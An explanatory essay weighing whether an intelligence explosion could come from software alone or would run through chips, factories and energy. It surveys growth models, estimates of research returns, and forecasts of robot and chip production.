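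The whole dispute is about this condition. People who hold the economy-wide view think AI developers will keep needing more from outside as their software improves, and so will soon reach a ceiling. Proponents of a software-only explosion think better software will reduce what each further improvement requires. The part's starting size, 1 per cent of the whole, doesn't show who is right, and neither does the fact that it has always had suppliers. In any case, an intelligence explosion would not require AI to produce more than the rest of the economy.

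### Parts that outgrew their surroundings

Some small parts of larger systems have outgrown their surroundings, or come close enough to transform them. Early humans were one species among millions. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, estimates that the farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast as the human population had grown before. Humans still account for only about a ten-thousandth of the mass of living things, but by clearing forests and grassland for crops and herds, they gained control of land and sunlight that had supported other species.

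Vinding objects that human brains were only part of the reason. Long-finned pilot whales have more than twice as many neurons as humans in the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of thinking, but they have built nothing. Humans also had skilled hands, an upright walk and a voice suited to speech. Vinding also argues that the step from no symbolic language to an advanced one can happen only once, so we shouldn't expect AI to get ahead of us by repeating it. Both are fair objections to treating early humans as a forecast for AI, but humans are still a counterexample to the general claim that a part can't get far ahead of its surroundings.

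Britain in the Industrial Revolution is closer to the case of a company in an economy. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from about 2 per cent in 1750 to about 23 per cent in 1880. This large rise, spread over 130 years, required British output to grow only about 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. Britain's share then fell as other countries industrialised with similar methods.

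Britain had plenty of coal, but it had to import all its raw cotton and a growing share of its food. The cotton supply kept pace because growers elsewhere produced far more. In the United States, where enslaved people did most of the work, the harvest grew from a few thousand bales in 1790 to about four million in 1860. When the American Civil War cut off that supply, mills across Lancashire closed or cut their hours. British industry had depended on American cotton throughout, but for seventy years this did not hold it back.

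A tumour is the closest example to a neuron, because it usually begins with a single cell. The cell acquires mutations that let it and its descendants keep dividing when they should stop. At first they live on oxygen that seeps in from nearby blood vessels, which is enough for a lump a millimetre or two across. To grow further, a tumour needs its own blood supply. The surgeon Judah Folkman proposed in 1971 that tumours get one by releasing substances that make the body grow new vessels towards them. A tumour can kill the body while it is still a small fraction of the body's weight, and it then dies too because it still depends on the body.

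Tomasik also gives the example of the United States during and after the Second World War, which used its resources to become better at producing resources. It developed nuclear weapons and gained enormous influence over other countries, but did not take over the world.

These cases refute the idea that a part can't grow faster than the whole it depends on. They give much less support to the claim that software could produce an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, because each part grew by drawing more from its surroundings. Early humans took more land, Britain bought more cotton, and tumours grow more blood vessels. A software-only explosion would have to happen without any more chips. The cases are therefore better precedents for an explosion that spreads through the physical economy than for one inside a data centre.

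### A brain region instead of a neuron

A single program may be the wrong thing to compare with a neuron. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used to report on data centres as a journalist. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), he recalls that the software he studied joined all the computers in a data centre into "a single vast quantity" of computing. An AI laboratory with several data centres could run many copies of its models, which would divide up the research and exchange results. Such a group resembles a region of the brain more than a single neuron. NEXT Conference's *Rethinking intelligence* (2025) describes the brain itself as social, with areas of the cortex that communicate and collaborate much like a community.

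Brain regions are also more adaptable than single neurons. Tomasik mentions that blind people can use the visual cortex to process sound. A laboratory could likewise move its AI workers from writing code to designing experiments when that became more urgent.

Putting many workers together doesn't automatically produce a greater mind. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2015 that no team of chimpanzees, however large, could learn to write, and no team of ordinary eight-year-olds could beat a chess grandmaster. Readers pointed out that the same reasoning would rule out brains, since no neuron can write or play chess. Alexander replied that brains have these abilities mainly because evolution organised the neurons. Tomasik, who describes the exchange, answers that human organisations evolve too, because well-run companies last longer and others copy their methods. He concedes that companies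 gain much less from good organisation than neurons do.

A million copies of an AI system that all make the same mistake might be little better than one. But each copy could already do research, so an AI laboratory would not have to build intelligence from unintelligent parts. It would need to organise the copies well, as a good university or company organises its staff, and it could test different arrangements much faster than a company can reorganise.

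How much such a laboratory could do without the rest of the world depends on how much labour a given advance takes. Tomasik sees this as a main point of contention. He gives the example of Watson, the IBM program that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Fifteen people built it in about four years, or 60 person-years, but they used tools that millions of others had developed, and Watson was a small advance compared with a general intelligence. A million AI researchers would put in that much work in about half an hour, if the job could be divided so finely. They would also have the existing tools from the start, as IBM's team did, but they would be held up if the next advance needed new tools that only outsiders could make.

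A defender of the comparison can accept all this and use a brain region instead of a neuron. If the region that plans movements became a thousand times faster while the rest of the brain stayed the same, it would finish each plan almost at once and then wait for information from the eyes about what had happened. Its speed would be nearly useless, because its job is to respond to the other parts. Research may be similar. Tomasik doubts that a random person cut off from society could have worked out general relativity in a lifetime, and he thinks the same is true of a single AI with human-level abilities. People achieve what they do with the help of a culture that has built up slowly by trial and error.

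This is the best version of the argument because it explains how dependence could hold a part back. It also implies that the answer depends on the task. A brain region that plans movements needs constant information from outside, but a person can work on a proof for hours with her eyes shut. AI research is somewhere in between. A laboratory's researchers get most of their answers from experiments on its own computers, so they would often be waiting for those experiments rather than for the economy, though the wait could still be long.

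Brains also show that a system can improve a great deal without getting bigger. An adult who learns to read gains a new ability with roughly the same number of neurons and about the same energy use. This is a better parallel for software progress on fixed hardware than the growth of a tumour or an empire. The defender can point out that she probably had a teacher, and that learning slows down. Tomasik quotes Hanson's observation that students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Unlike a student, who can't redesign her own brain to make the next lesson easier, AI researchers could redesign the systems that do their research, though the gains from that might diminish too.

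The comparison still works as an argument against the idea it was meant to counter, that a lone program could outgrow everyone else without help. It is also a useful reminder that intelligence often belongs to a group and its tools rather than to any one member. But it doesn't show how far a large group of AI researchers could get with the computers they already have.

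## The case that software can do it alone

The case for a software-only explosion rests on a feedback loop. Better software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers, or better ones, on the chips it already owns, and those researchers improve the software again. People who make this case accept that good ideas get harder to find, but they think the supply of researchers could grow faster than the difficulty.

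### Spending thought to get more thought

Yudkowsky set out an early version of this argument in 2013. He asked how much more intelligent an AI would become by applying its intelligence to improving itself, and called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment. The AI might develop larger systems, faster ones or better algorithms, and any of these would give it more intelligence to reinvest.

The returns to self-improvement could be tiny. For many problems in computer science, steady gains in performance take exponentially more computation. Yudkowsky describes an AI that puts work *w* into improving itself and gains log(*w*). If it reinvests the gain, it gets log(*w* + log *w*). With *w* at 1,000, reinvesting raises the result from 6.908 to 6.915, or about a tenth of one per cent. In such a world, building a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would not be worthwhile, because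 they would get so little more done than one.

Yudkowsky bases his expectation of better returns on human evolution. Modern humans did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*. He admits that this is a drastic simplification, but he takes it as a sign that minds in this range did not become steeply harder to improve. It is weak evidence for the fixed-hardware claim, because brains roughly tripled in size over the same period and we can't tell what better design alone would have achieved.

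The reaction in the Chicago reactor, Yudkowsky's illustration of self-sustaining growth, doubled only every two minutes because it depended on neutrons that came late. These made up about 0.6 per cent of the total and came from fission products that took time to break down. Without them, each neutron would have led to only 0.9946 new ones and the reaction would have died out. If prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had been enough to bring that figure to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, "without the need to build new chip factories first". Better chips correspond to the late neutrons in this comparison, and the process doesn't have to wait for them if software gains are enough by themselves.

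In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that focused effort can answer the objection that one project is tiny compared with the rest of the world. A thousand people working on one system might improve it more than a million working on other things.

Tomasik replies with the example of Watson, whose 15 builders were focused but relied on tools made elsewhere. The example shows that a count of a project's own staff leaves out most of the work behind its product. This doesn't refute Bostrom, because any project today also starts with tools made by the rest of the world. But it makes his argument depend on how many workers a project can focus on one system, and Watson had only 15.

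Tomasik raises another doubt about what happens when AI takes over the research. People now improve systems less capable than themselves, which is usually easier than improving an equal. He compares today's AI to a company that can copy the market leader as it catches up. An AI that has to improve on itself has no leader to copy. If he is right, the AIs doing the research would need a large advantage in numbers or speed to make up for the harder task.

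### Millions of researchers on existing chips

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the modern argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written in 2025 for the research organisation Forethought. Both also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues. They replace Yudkowsky's single self-improving AI with a workforce of AIs, which can use each better algorithm in its research immediately, without waiting for new factories.

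Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce from tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Models working on a set of AI research tasks produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands of people.

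This calculation assumes today's running costs and assigns every available chip to research, with none left to serve customers. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, AI researchers would still outnumber the human researchers at any company.

The workforce could then grow without new chips. The price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If the number of AI researchers rose at the same rates, it would grow a hundredfold in just over two years at the slowest rate and in about eight months at the fastest. The American research population took seven decades to grow that much. Some of the fall in price came from better hardware, though, so software alone would take longer.

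Chan and colleagues argue that more researchers would matter by asking what would happen if a company had a tenth as many human researchers, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. Progress would probably slow dramatically. This is reasonable evidence that research labour matters today, but it doesn't show how much a tenfold increase would help, because adding workers can raise output by less than removing them lowers it. For example, a bakery with ten bakers would lose more bread if nine left than it would gain by hiring ninety more.

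The argument also depends on AI doing nearly all of the research. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, and the rest had to wait for them, even infinitely fast AI could make research at most ten times faster. Most models of a software-only explosion therefore start when AI can replace every human researcher.

### When progress speeds up

Economists have a standard formula for how research leads to progress, and it gives a precise condition for the loop to accelerate. Let *A* be software efficiency and *L* the amount of research labour. The growth rate of *A* is

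(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *c* *L*^λ *A*^(−β),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to add researchers who work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast because they duplicate work or get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then each time software efficiency doubles, the same researchers raise it by only half as large a percentage in a year.

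While people do the research, *L* grows slowly. If AI does all of it on fixed hardware, a doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so *L* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this into the formula gives

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *c* *k*^λ *A*^(λ−β).

The returns to research, *r*, are λ/β. The growth rate rises as software improves if *r* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Over a long period of steady growth, *r* also equals the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is how researchers estimate it from past data.

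Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose that β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months:

| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.15 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Second doubling | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 41.8 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| All ten doublings | 20.2 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

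Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. At an *r* of 1.2, they take nearly six years, which is faster than before but too slow to call an explosion.

The starting speed matters as much as *r*. If the arrival of AI researchers immediately made software progress eight times faster, the first doubling would take six weeks, and all the times in the table would be divided by eight. Ten doublings would then take less than nine months at an *r* of 1.2. Even at 0.8, the first five would take ten months, compared with five years at the old pace. So an *r* below 1 rules out continued acceleration, but software could still make years of progress in months before slowing down.

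The formula can't hold forever. With *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, it gives infinitely good software after about seven years and nine months. Chan and colleagues point out that this is impossible, because hardware can run only so fast and researchers have to solve some problems in sequence. They add that economists have tested formulas like this one against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

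### Estimates of *r*

The most detailed attempt to estimate *r* for a fully automated laboratory is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It starts from Epoch AI's data on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Each time the number of researchers there doubled, the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times. Forethought then adjusts that figure for the differences between computer vision in the past and an AI laboratory with a fixed stock of chips:

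| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (computer vision) | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Laboratories also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up many of the easier ideas by 2030 | 1.2 |

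The final figure is a guess based on other guesses, and modest changes would move it below 1. For example, the first adjustment converts better AI into an equivalent number of extra copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought chose 2. With everything else the same, using 1.7 gives an *r* of about 1.0, and using 2.5 gives about 1.5. Forethought allows for such errors by giving *r* a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

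Ho and Whitfill, whose 2025 paper called for more experiments on this question, made their own estimates for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which can miss people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped.

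Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate how fast progress would accelerate. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

The 17-month estimate depends heavily on λ. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe of people or programs working in parallel, and Forethought uses 0.6. If λ is 0.6 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about three years instead of 17 months. Two people could therefore agree on *r* and still disagree about whether to expect an explosion.

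The estimates also mostly concern the compute needed to train a model, whereas the loop depends on how many AI researchers a laboratory can run, and therefore on the compute needed to run each one. Forethought roughly estimates that *r* is between 1 and 2 for running efficiency alone. Past data may overstate *r*, because the supply of compute was growing rapidly. They may understate it if a few brilliant AI researchers could make discoveries that no number of mediocre ones could. On balance the evidence slightly favours a value above 1, but nobody has measured *r* under the conditions of such a loop.

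### How far and how fast

Forethought used its estimates to forecast the size of a software explosion. The forecast assumes that AI has fully automated AI research, compute stops growing, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks. At the start, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as that researcher and thinks 30 times as fast, so the laboratory has 900 times as much research labour.

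Forethought's central guess is that software would improve eight times as fast as in recent years, with a range from 2 to 32. The guess is based partly on a survey of five AI researchers. Their average answer about the total effect implied software progress about 10 times as fast, while their answers about separate causes, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied 28 times. Forethought chose a lower number partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

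Forethought also had to guess how much software could improve before reaching a limit. By one estimate, a human brain performs 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime. Forethought supposes that training the first AI able to automate research would take about 10^28, or ten thousand times as many. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a ten-thousandfold gain. Forethought thinks software could go well beyond that, because people learn from poor material, don't live long enough to learn for thousands of years, and can't copy knowledge directly into one another's heads. Altogether, it allows for gains of between 10^6 and 10^16 times, a range it calls a massive uncertainty.

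It then ran the model many times with different values drawn from these ranges:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of AI progress from all causes. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to more compute, so to produce three years of overall progress alone, software would have to improve as much as it usually does in six. Three years separated GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model that could barely stay on topic, from the first version of ChatGPT.

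The percentages are rough. For example, the model gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump, but that follows directly from Forethought's choice of a range for *r* centred on 1.2. Forethought calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Its more useful finding is that a very large explosion, with ten years of progress in one, would require software to start a long way from its limits and *r* to stay high until software gets close to them. Forethought thinks both are possible but unlikely.

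The forecast is much more cautious than Yudkowsky's in 2013, which allowed for an explosion lasting days or even seconds. But it is bolder than that of the sceptics Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would get past a tenfold gain in efficiency, which is about one year of progress at the recent pace.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Even the cautious forecast needs rapid growth to continue for a while, but the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that we have little reason to expect that. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and those that remain are deeper and warier. For example, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s.

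Thorstad's most relevant example is Moore's law. Chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up the pace only by using far more labour and money. Thorstad accepts that AI researchers would have some advantages over people, such as a better memory for what others have found. But he thinks the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them, and that even a slow decline in productivity becomes severe over many rounds of self-improvement.

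The reply is that the formula already includes this decline, as β. In the earlier example, with β at 1 and *r* at 1.2, the original researchers would make progress at only a thousandth of their former rate after ten doublings. Thorstad is right that the difficulty compounds, but the workforce does too. The laboratory would now have a thousand times as many researchers, and with λ at 1.2 they would together make progress four times as fast as at the beginning.

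Declining research productivity is not, by itself, evidence that *r* is below 1, and Moore's law gives some support to the opposite view. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. The effort needed to keep up that pace rose eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. Dividing the doublings in capacity by the doublings in effort gives an *r* of about five. Ideas about chips got harder to find, but much more slowly than chips improved. The figure overstates what extra researchers alone could have done because, as Chan and colleagues note, the measure of effort includes equipment as well as labour. The high *r* produced no explosion because chips could not do the research that improved them.

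Thorstad has another argument that is harder to answer this way. Computers have become exponentially more powerful, but their performance at tasks such as chess, weather prediction and protein folding has improved only linearly. Perhaps more efficient software would likewise yield only slightly better researchers. This objection doesn't apply if a laboratory uses the efficiency gains to run more copies, because the number of researchers doesn't depend on how intelligence is measured. But if it uses them to train more capable systems, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gains, an assumption they call questionable.

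Thorstad's strongest point is that an intelligence explosion requires rapid growth to last. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Thorstad applies the same caution to Bostrom, who modelled an AI whose intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Nothing in the record of AI research supports a constant *r* over so large a range. Forethought's forecast is less vulnerable to this criticism because its model lowers *r* with each doubling and its central claim concerns three years of progress.

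### One laboratory or several

None of these calculations requires the whole loop to run inside one company. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats self-improvement as something that a whole system of research does, including its people, computers and procedures. His threshold is the ratio

*R* = χ*a*/σ.

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations if *R* is above 1, and its effect dies away if *R* is below 1.

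Laboratories that learn from one another can pass this threshold together even if none would pass it alone. Suppose there are two, and a gain of one unit at either leads to a further gain of 0.7 units at the same laboratory and 0.5 at the other. Progress at either laboratory alone would die out, because each gain would be only 0.7 times the last. But if both gain one unit, each next gains 0.7 from its own work and 0.5 from the other's, for a total of 1.2, and the gains keep growing. Hanson doubted that one project would pull far ahead of the rest, citing the spread of ideas between firms. He may be right, but the same spread of ideas makes an intelligence explosion across the whole group easier.

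To pull far ahead, a single laboratory would need to keep its gains to itself. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two comparisons. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by about 3, because China could easily adopt what richer countries already knew. Our ancestors, by contrast, moved steadily further ahead of chimpanzees because useful genes didn't cross between the species. AI companies fall in between, since they keep many methods secret but hire one another's staff and read the same papers.

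Burtsev's model also limits speed, because an improvement helps research only after it reaches a working successor. If each generation takes six months to build and *R* is 2, the extra gains can't double faster than every six months, no matter how many researchers work on them. Chan and colleagues say that large training runs can now take three months or more. A laboratory could shorten the cycle by updating an existing model instead of training a new one, but it isn't clear how far that approach can go.

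### A new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects an even more sudden change, and his scenario hardly depends on *r*. He thinks large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent, but he expects somebody will eventually discover a different kind of learning algorithm that is closer to the human brain's and needs very little compute. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run a system with human abilities. Among modern arguments, his comes closest to defending the old idea of one program that leaps ahead of everyone.

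Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, has a broadly similar structure throughout, and the instructions for building the whole brain have to fit into a fairly small genome. Yet people with essentially the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there must be a fairly simple learning method that neuroscientists and programmers don't yet understand.

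In his scenario, researchers struggle for years with a program that does nothing remarkable. Once it begins to do impressive work, reaching superintelligence might take at most 30 person-years of further research, spread over no more than two calendar years. Self-improvement could speed this up, but he doesn't think it is necessary. A program that has taught itself as much as a person knows could keep learning, much as AlphaZero kept improving after it passed the best human players.

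If Byrnes is right, much of the economy-wide argument stops mattering. A program that fits on one graphics card doesn't need new factories or a large company, and tens of thousands of groups could afford to build it. It would start with hardware and knowledge that other people supplied, but it would need almost nothing more from them.

The brain shows that a much more efficient learner than today's AI is physically possible. It doesn't show that anyone is close to building one, or that it would fit on a graphics card. Byrnes estimates that training one would take a thousandth of the computation language models used in 2022. The largest of those took roughly 10^24 to 10^25 operations, so his estimate is a hundred to a thousand times lower than the one Forethought uses for human learning. Memory is also a problem, because the brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for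 each would take about three thousand times the memory of a high-end gaming card. Byrnes could answer that most of those connections are redundant, but that is also a guess until somebody understands how the brain learns.

His doubts about language models have become harder to defend. He argues that nearly all their power comes from imitating human writing, which would keep them near the limits of what people already know. Chan and colleagues describe more recent training in mathematics and programming, where models make their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. This is closer to how AlphaZero learned, and it doesn't require a person to have found the answer first.

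## The case for an explosion that runs through chips, factories and energy

A software explosion might run out of better algorithms or of chips to test them on. People who hold the third position expect rapid progress to resume later, because AI would be helping to build the chips. They agree with Vinding that AI can't outpace the physical economy for long. But they think the economy itself could grow explosively once machines do the work, which Vinding doubted.

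### Workers that a factory can make

Companies can order more lorries, but new workers take about twenty years to grow up. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which he first announced in 1998, works out what would change if companies could also order machines that do workers' jobs.

He started with a standard formula for an economy's output, *Y*. With the numbers from his main example, it is

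*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.25 × *K*^0.5 × *M*^0.02,

where *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers, *K* is all other capital, from factories to education, and *A* is the general level of technology. The exponents measure how much each input matters. For example, 10 per cent more labour raises output by about 2.5 per cent.

Hanson then split labour into people and machines intelligent enough to replace them. At first the machines cost more than they can earn, so nobody buys any, and labour grows only as fast as the population. But computers keep getting cheaper, and eventually a machine worker earns enough to repay its cost. Investors then keep buying machines, and the labour force grows as fast as investment allows.

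He assumed that technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the population grows by 1.5 per cent, and the price of computers halves every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.7 per cent a year. Before machines replace people, the economy grows at

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year.

The top line adds up the sources of growth. Dividing by the bottom line allows for reinvestment, since extra output pays for more capital, which produces more output. Once machines do the work, labour's 0.25 moves from people to computers:

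(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year.

If machines took over all of labour's role, the economy would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If people kept a fifth of that role, perhaps because customers liked human service, it would double every 27 months.

Nearly all of the increase comes from the falling price of computers. If the price stopped falling, the second formula would give 1% / 0.23, or 4.3 per cent, which is no faster than before. If the price halved every four years instead of two, growth would be about 25 per cent. Hanson called his estimates conservative because he didn't assume that faster growth would speed up technology. But he also assumed that new machines are ready for work immediately and never wear out, which would raise any forecast of growth.

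The formula also helps explain Hanson's view that faster minds would raise output once without making it grow faster afterwards. Suppose output is 100 and grows by 4 per cent a year. If minds suddenly became fast enough to double output to 200, it would be 208 a year later, still growing at 4 per cent. Growth would stay higher only if minds kept getting faster or more numerous. Hanson said something similar in a 1998 online discussion of his paper, when a correspondent asked how a drastic rise in the efficiency of capital would affect growth models. He replied that standard models already include such gains unless there is a reason to expect their rate to change.

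This depends on his assumption of diminishing returns, under which doubling all the inputs in the formula less than doubles output. That assumption doesn't hold in an economy where robots make everything, including more robots. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) write in *The Industrial Explosion* that if robots in such an economy became twice as easy to make, their number would grow twice as fast from then on. A single improvement could therefore speed up growth for as long as materials and energy lasted.

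Hanson's model is about the economy, not intelligence. As Yudkowsky pointed out, it doesn't include an AI that is smarter than any person and can invent something smarter still. It does show how labour could stop limiting the supply of chips and power, a step that the argument for a software-only explosion leaves out.

### From data centres to robots

In a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman said he expected such growth to start with software, because a better program can run on every chip a company already owns, while a better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards.

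Chip factories already made tens of millions of advanced processors a year. Shulman supposed that AI software would become about as efficient as the human brain. Each processor could then work around the clock at the level of the best skilled people, doing the work of 40 or more of them. One year's chips would add the equivalent of hundreds of millions of workers.

With so much thinking available, physical labour would be in short supply. Shulman first suggests having AI direct human workers. An AI could watch through a worker's phone and explain each step through a headset, so that somebody with no training could do skilled construction work. Office workers who had lost their jobs could do this work too. Davidson and Hadshar guess that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold, with workers twice as productive, firms three times as well run and twice as many people doing manual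 work.

Robots would come next. The robot industry makes only hundreds of thousands of machines a year, but the car industry makes more than 60 million cars. Shulman calculates that a billion human-sized robots a year would weigh about the same as those cars. This is about right, since 60 million cars of 1.5 tonnes each weigh as much as a billion robots of 90 kilograms. He compares converting car factories to make robots with the Second World War, when American factories switched from civilian goods to weapons over several years. But a robot's hand needs many small, precise motors, and the factories that make those would have to expand too.

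Shulman thinks the robot population could soon double in less than a year, and later in months. Part of his evidence is how quickly machines would pay for themselves. In a second interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he noted that a chip costing $30,000 could earn its price in 300 hours if it did work worth $100 an hour. That return would give companies a strong incentive to buy more chips, but the calculation doesn't show how fast anyone could make them. The chipmaker TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and factories and equipment worth about $100 billion, so even its entire revenue for the year would not have covered the cost of duplicating them. The $100 wage also wouldn't last in Hanson's model, where wages eventually fall as fast as the price of computers.

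A better guide to the doubling time is how long machinery takes to produce its own value in new goods. In 2022, American manufacturers produced goods worth about half their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Davidson and Hadshar think good AI management could reduce this to a year or less, although their final estimate for real robots is a more cautious "few years". The number of industrial robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

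*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives a more detailed estimate. It uses American government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and assumes that machines do all the work but technology is otherwise unchanged. If the economy reinvested everything it made, it could double in about a year. If a moderate share went to consumption, doubling would take about two years. But the economy would first need several years to shift from services and consumer goods to machinery and metals. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would also use up most of the world's oil reserves. Solar and nuclear power could replace oil, but growth would be slower.

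These estimates depend on full automation. If people still had to do some essential part of the work, the number of people available would again limit growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, shortages of physical inputs and slow automation. Erdil and Besiroglu thought most of these were unlikely to be decisive and that explosive growth was plausible, but they did not think the evidence justified high confidence. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, they compared smart AI to horsepower, which was only one of many things that changed together in the Industrial Revolution, along with farming, transport, finance and law.

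Even an economy that doubled every year would not amount to an intelligence explosion. Compute capacity was already doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's figures. Companies have sustained that growth by spending a rising share of the world's money on chips, and the share can't rise forever. A fully automated economy could keep compute growing once the share levels off, but to compress years of AI progress into months, its growth would have to speed up well beyond one doubling a year.

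Davidson and Hadshar expect growth in the number of robots to speed up because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. They estimate from the record of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. The world would then have 512 times as many robots in just over five years. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, so much faster growth is physically possible, but nobody knows how to build a factory that copies itself as easily as flies reproduce.

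### Three loops at different speeds

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, separate the ways in which AI could speed up its own progress:

| Loop | What AI improves | How long one turn takes | Chance that it would accelerate by itself | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a new model, less to update an existing one | 50% | 10^12 times |
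| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the machines that make them | Months to bring a design into factories, and about a year to make as many chips as already exist | 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | The number of chips, and the factories, mines and power supply behind them | Years to build a chip factory | 80% | 10^5 times with energy captured on Earth |

Energy production also takes time to double. Shulman cites studies in which solar panels in sunny deserts take about eight months to produce as much energy as was used to make them. A solar industry would take longer to double its output, because it would also have to use energy to build new panel factories.

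The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. By this estimate, software has only about an even chance of keeping *r* above 1, while *r* for past hardware research was about 5. Chip production depends even less on research. If robots and factories can copy themselves, twice as many of them can make twice as many copies, and any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate. The percentages are rough judgments, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

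Davidson and colleagues also describe a "bumpy" scenario in which software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and the physical loops drive growth later. The example below illustrates this scenario with invented growth rates. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so each row's total is the sum of the doublings in computing power and in software efficiency.

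| Year | Doublings of software efficiency | Doublings of computing power | Doublings of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In the first year, AI researchers make software 64 times as efficient, while laboratories go on buying chips at the usual rate. By the third year, they have found most of the improvements that their computers allow, and companies move many of these researchers to chip design and the control of robots. Their first chip designs reach the factories in time to raise output in year four. Factories that AI helped plan in year two open at about the same time, and robots build more factories in the last two years.

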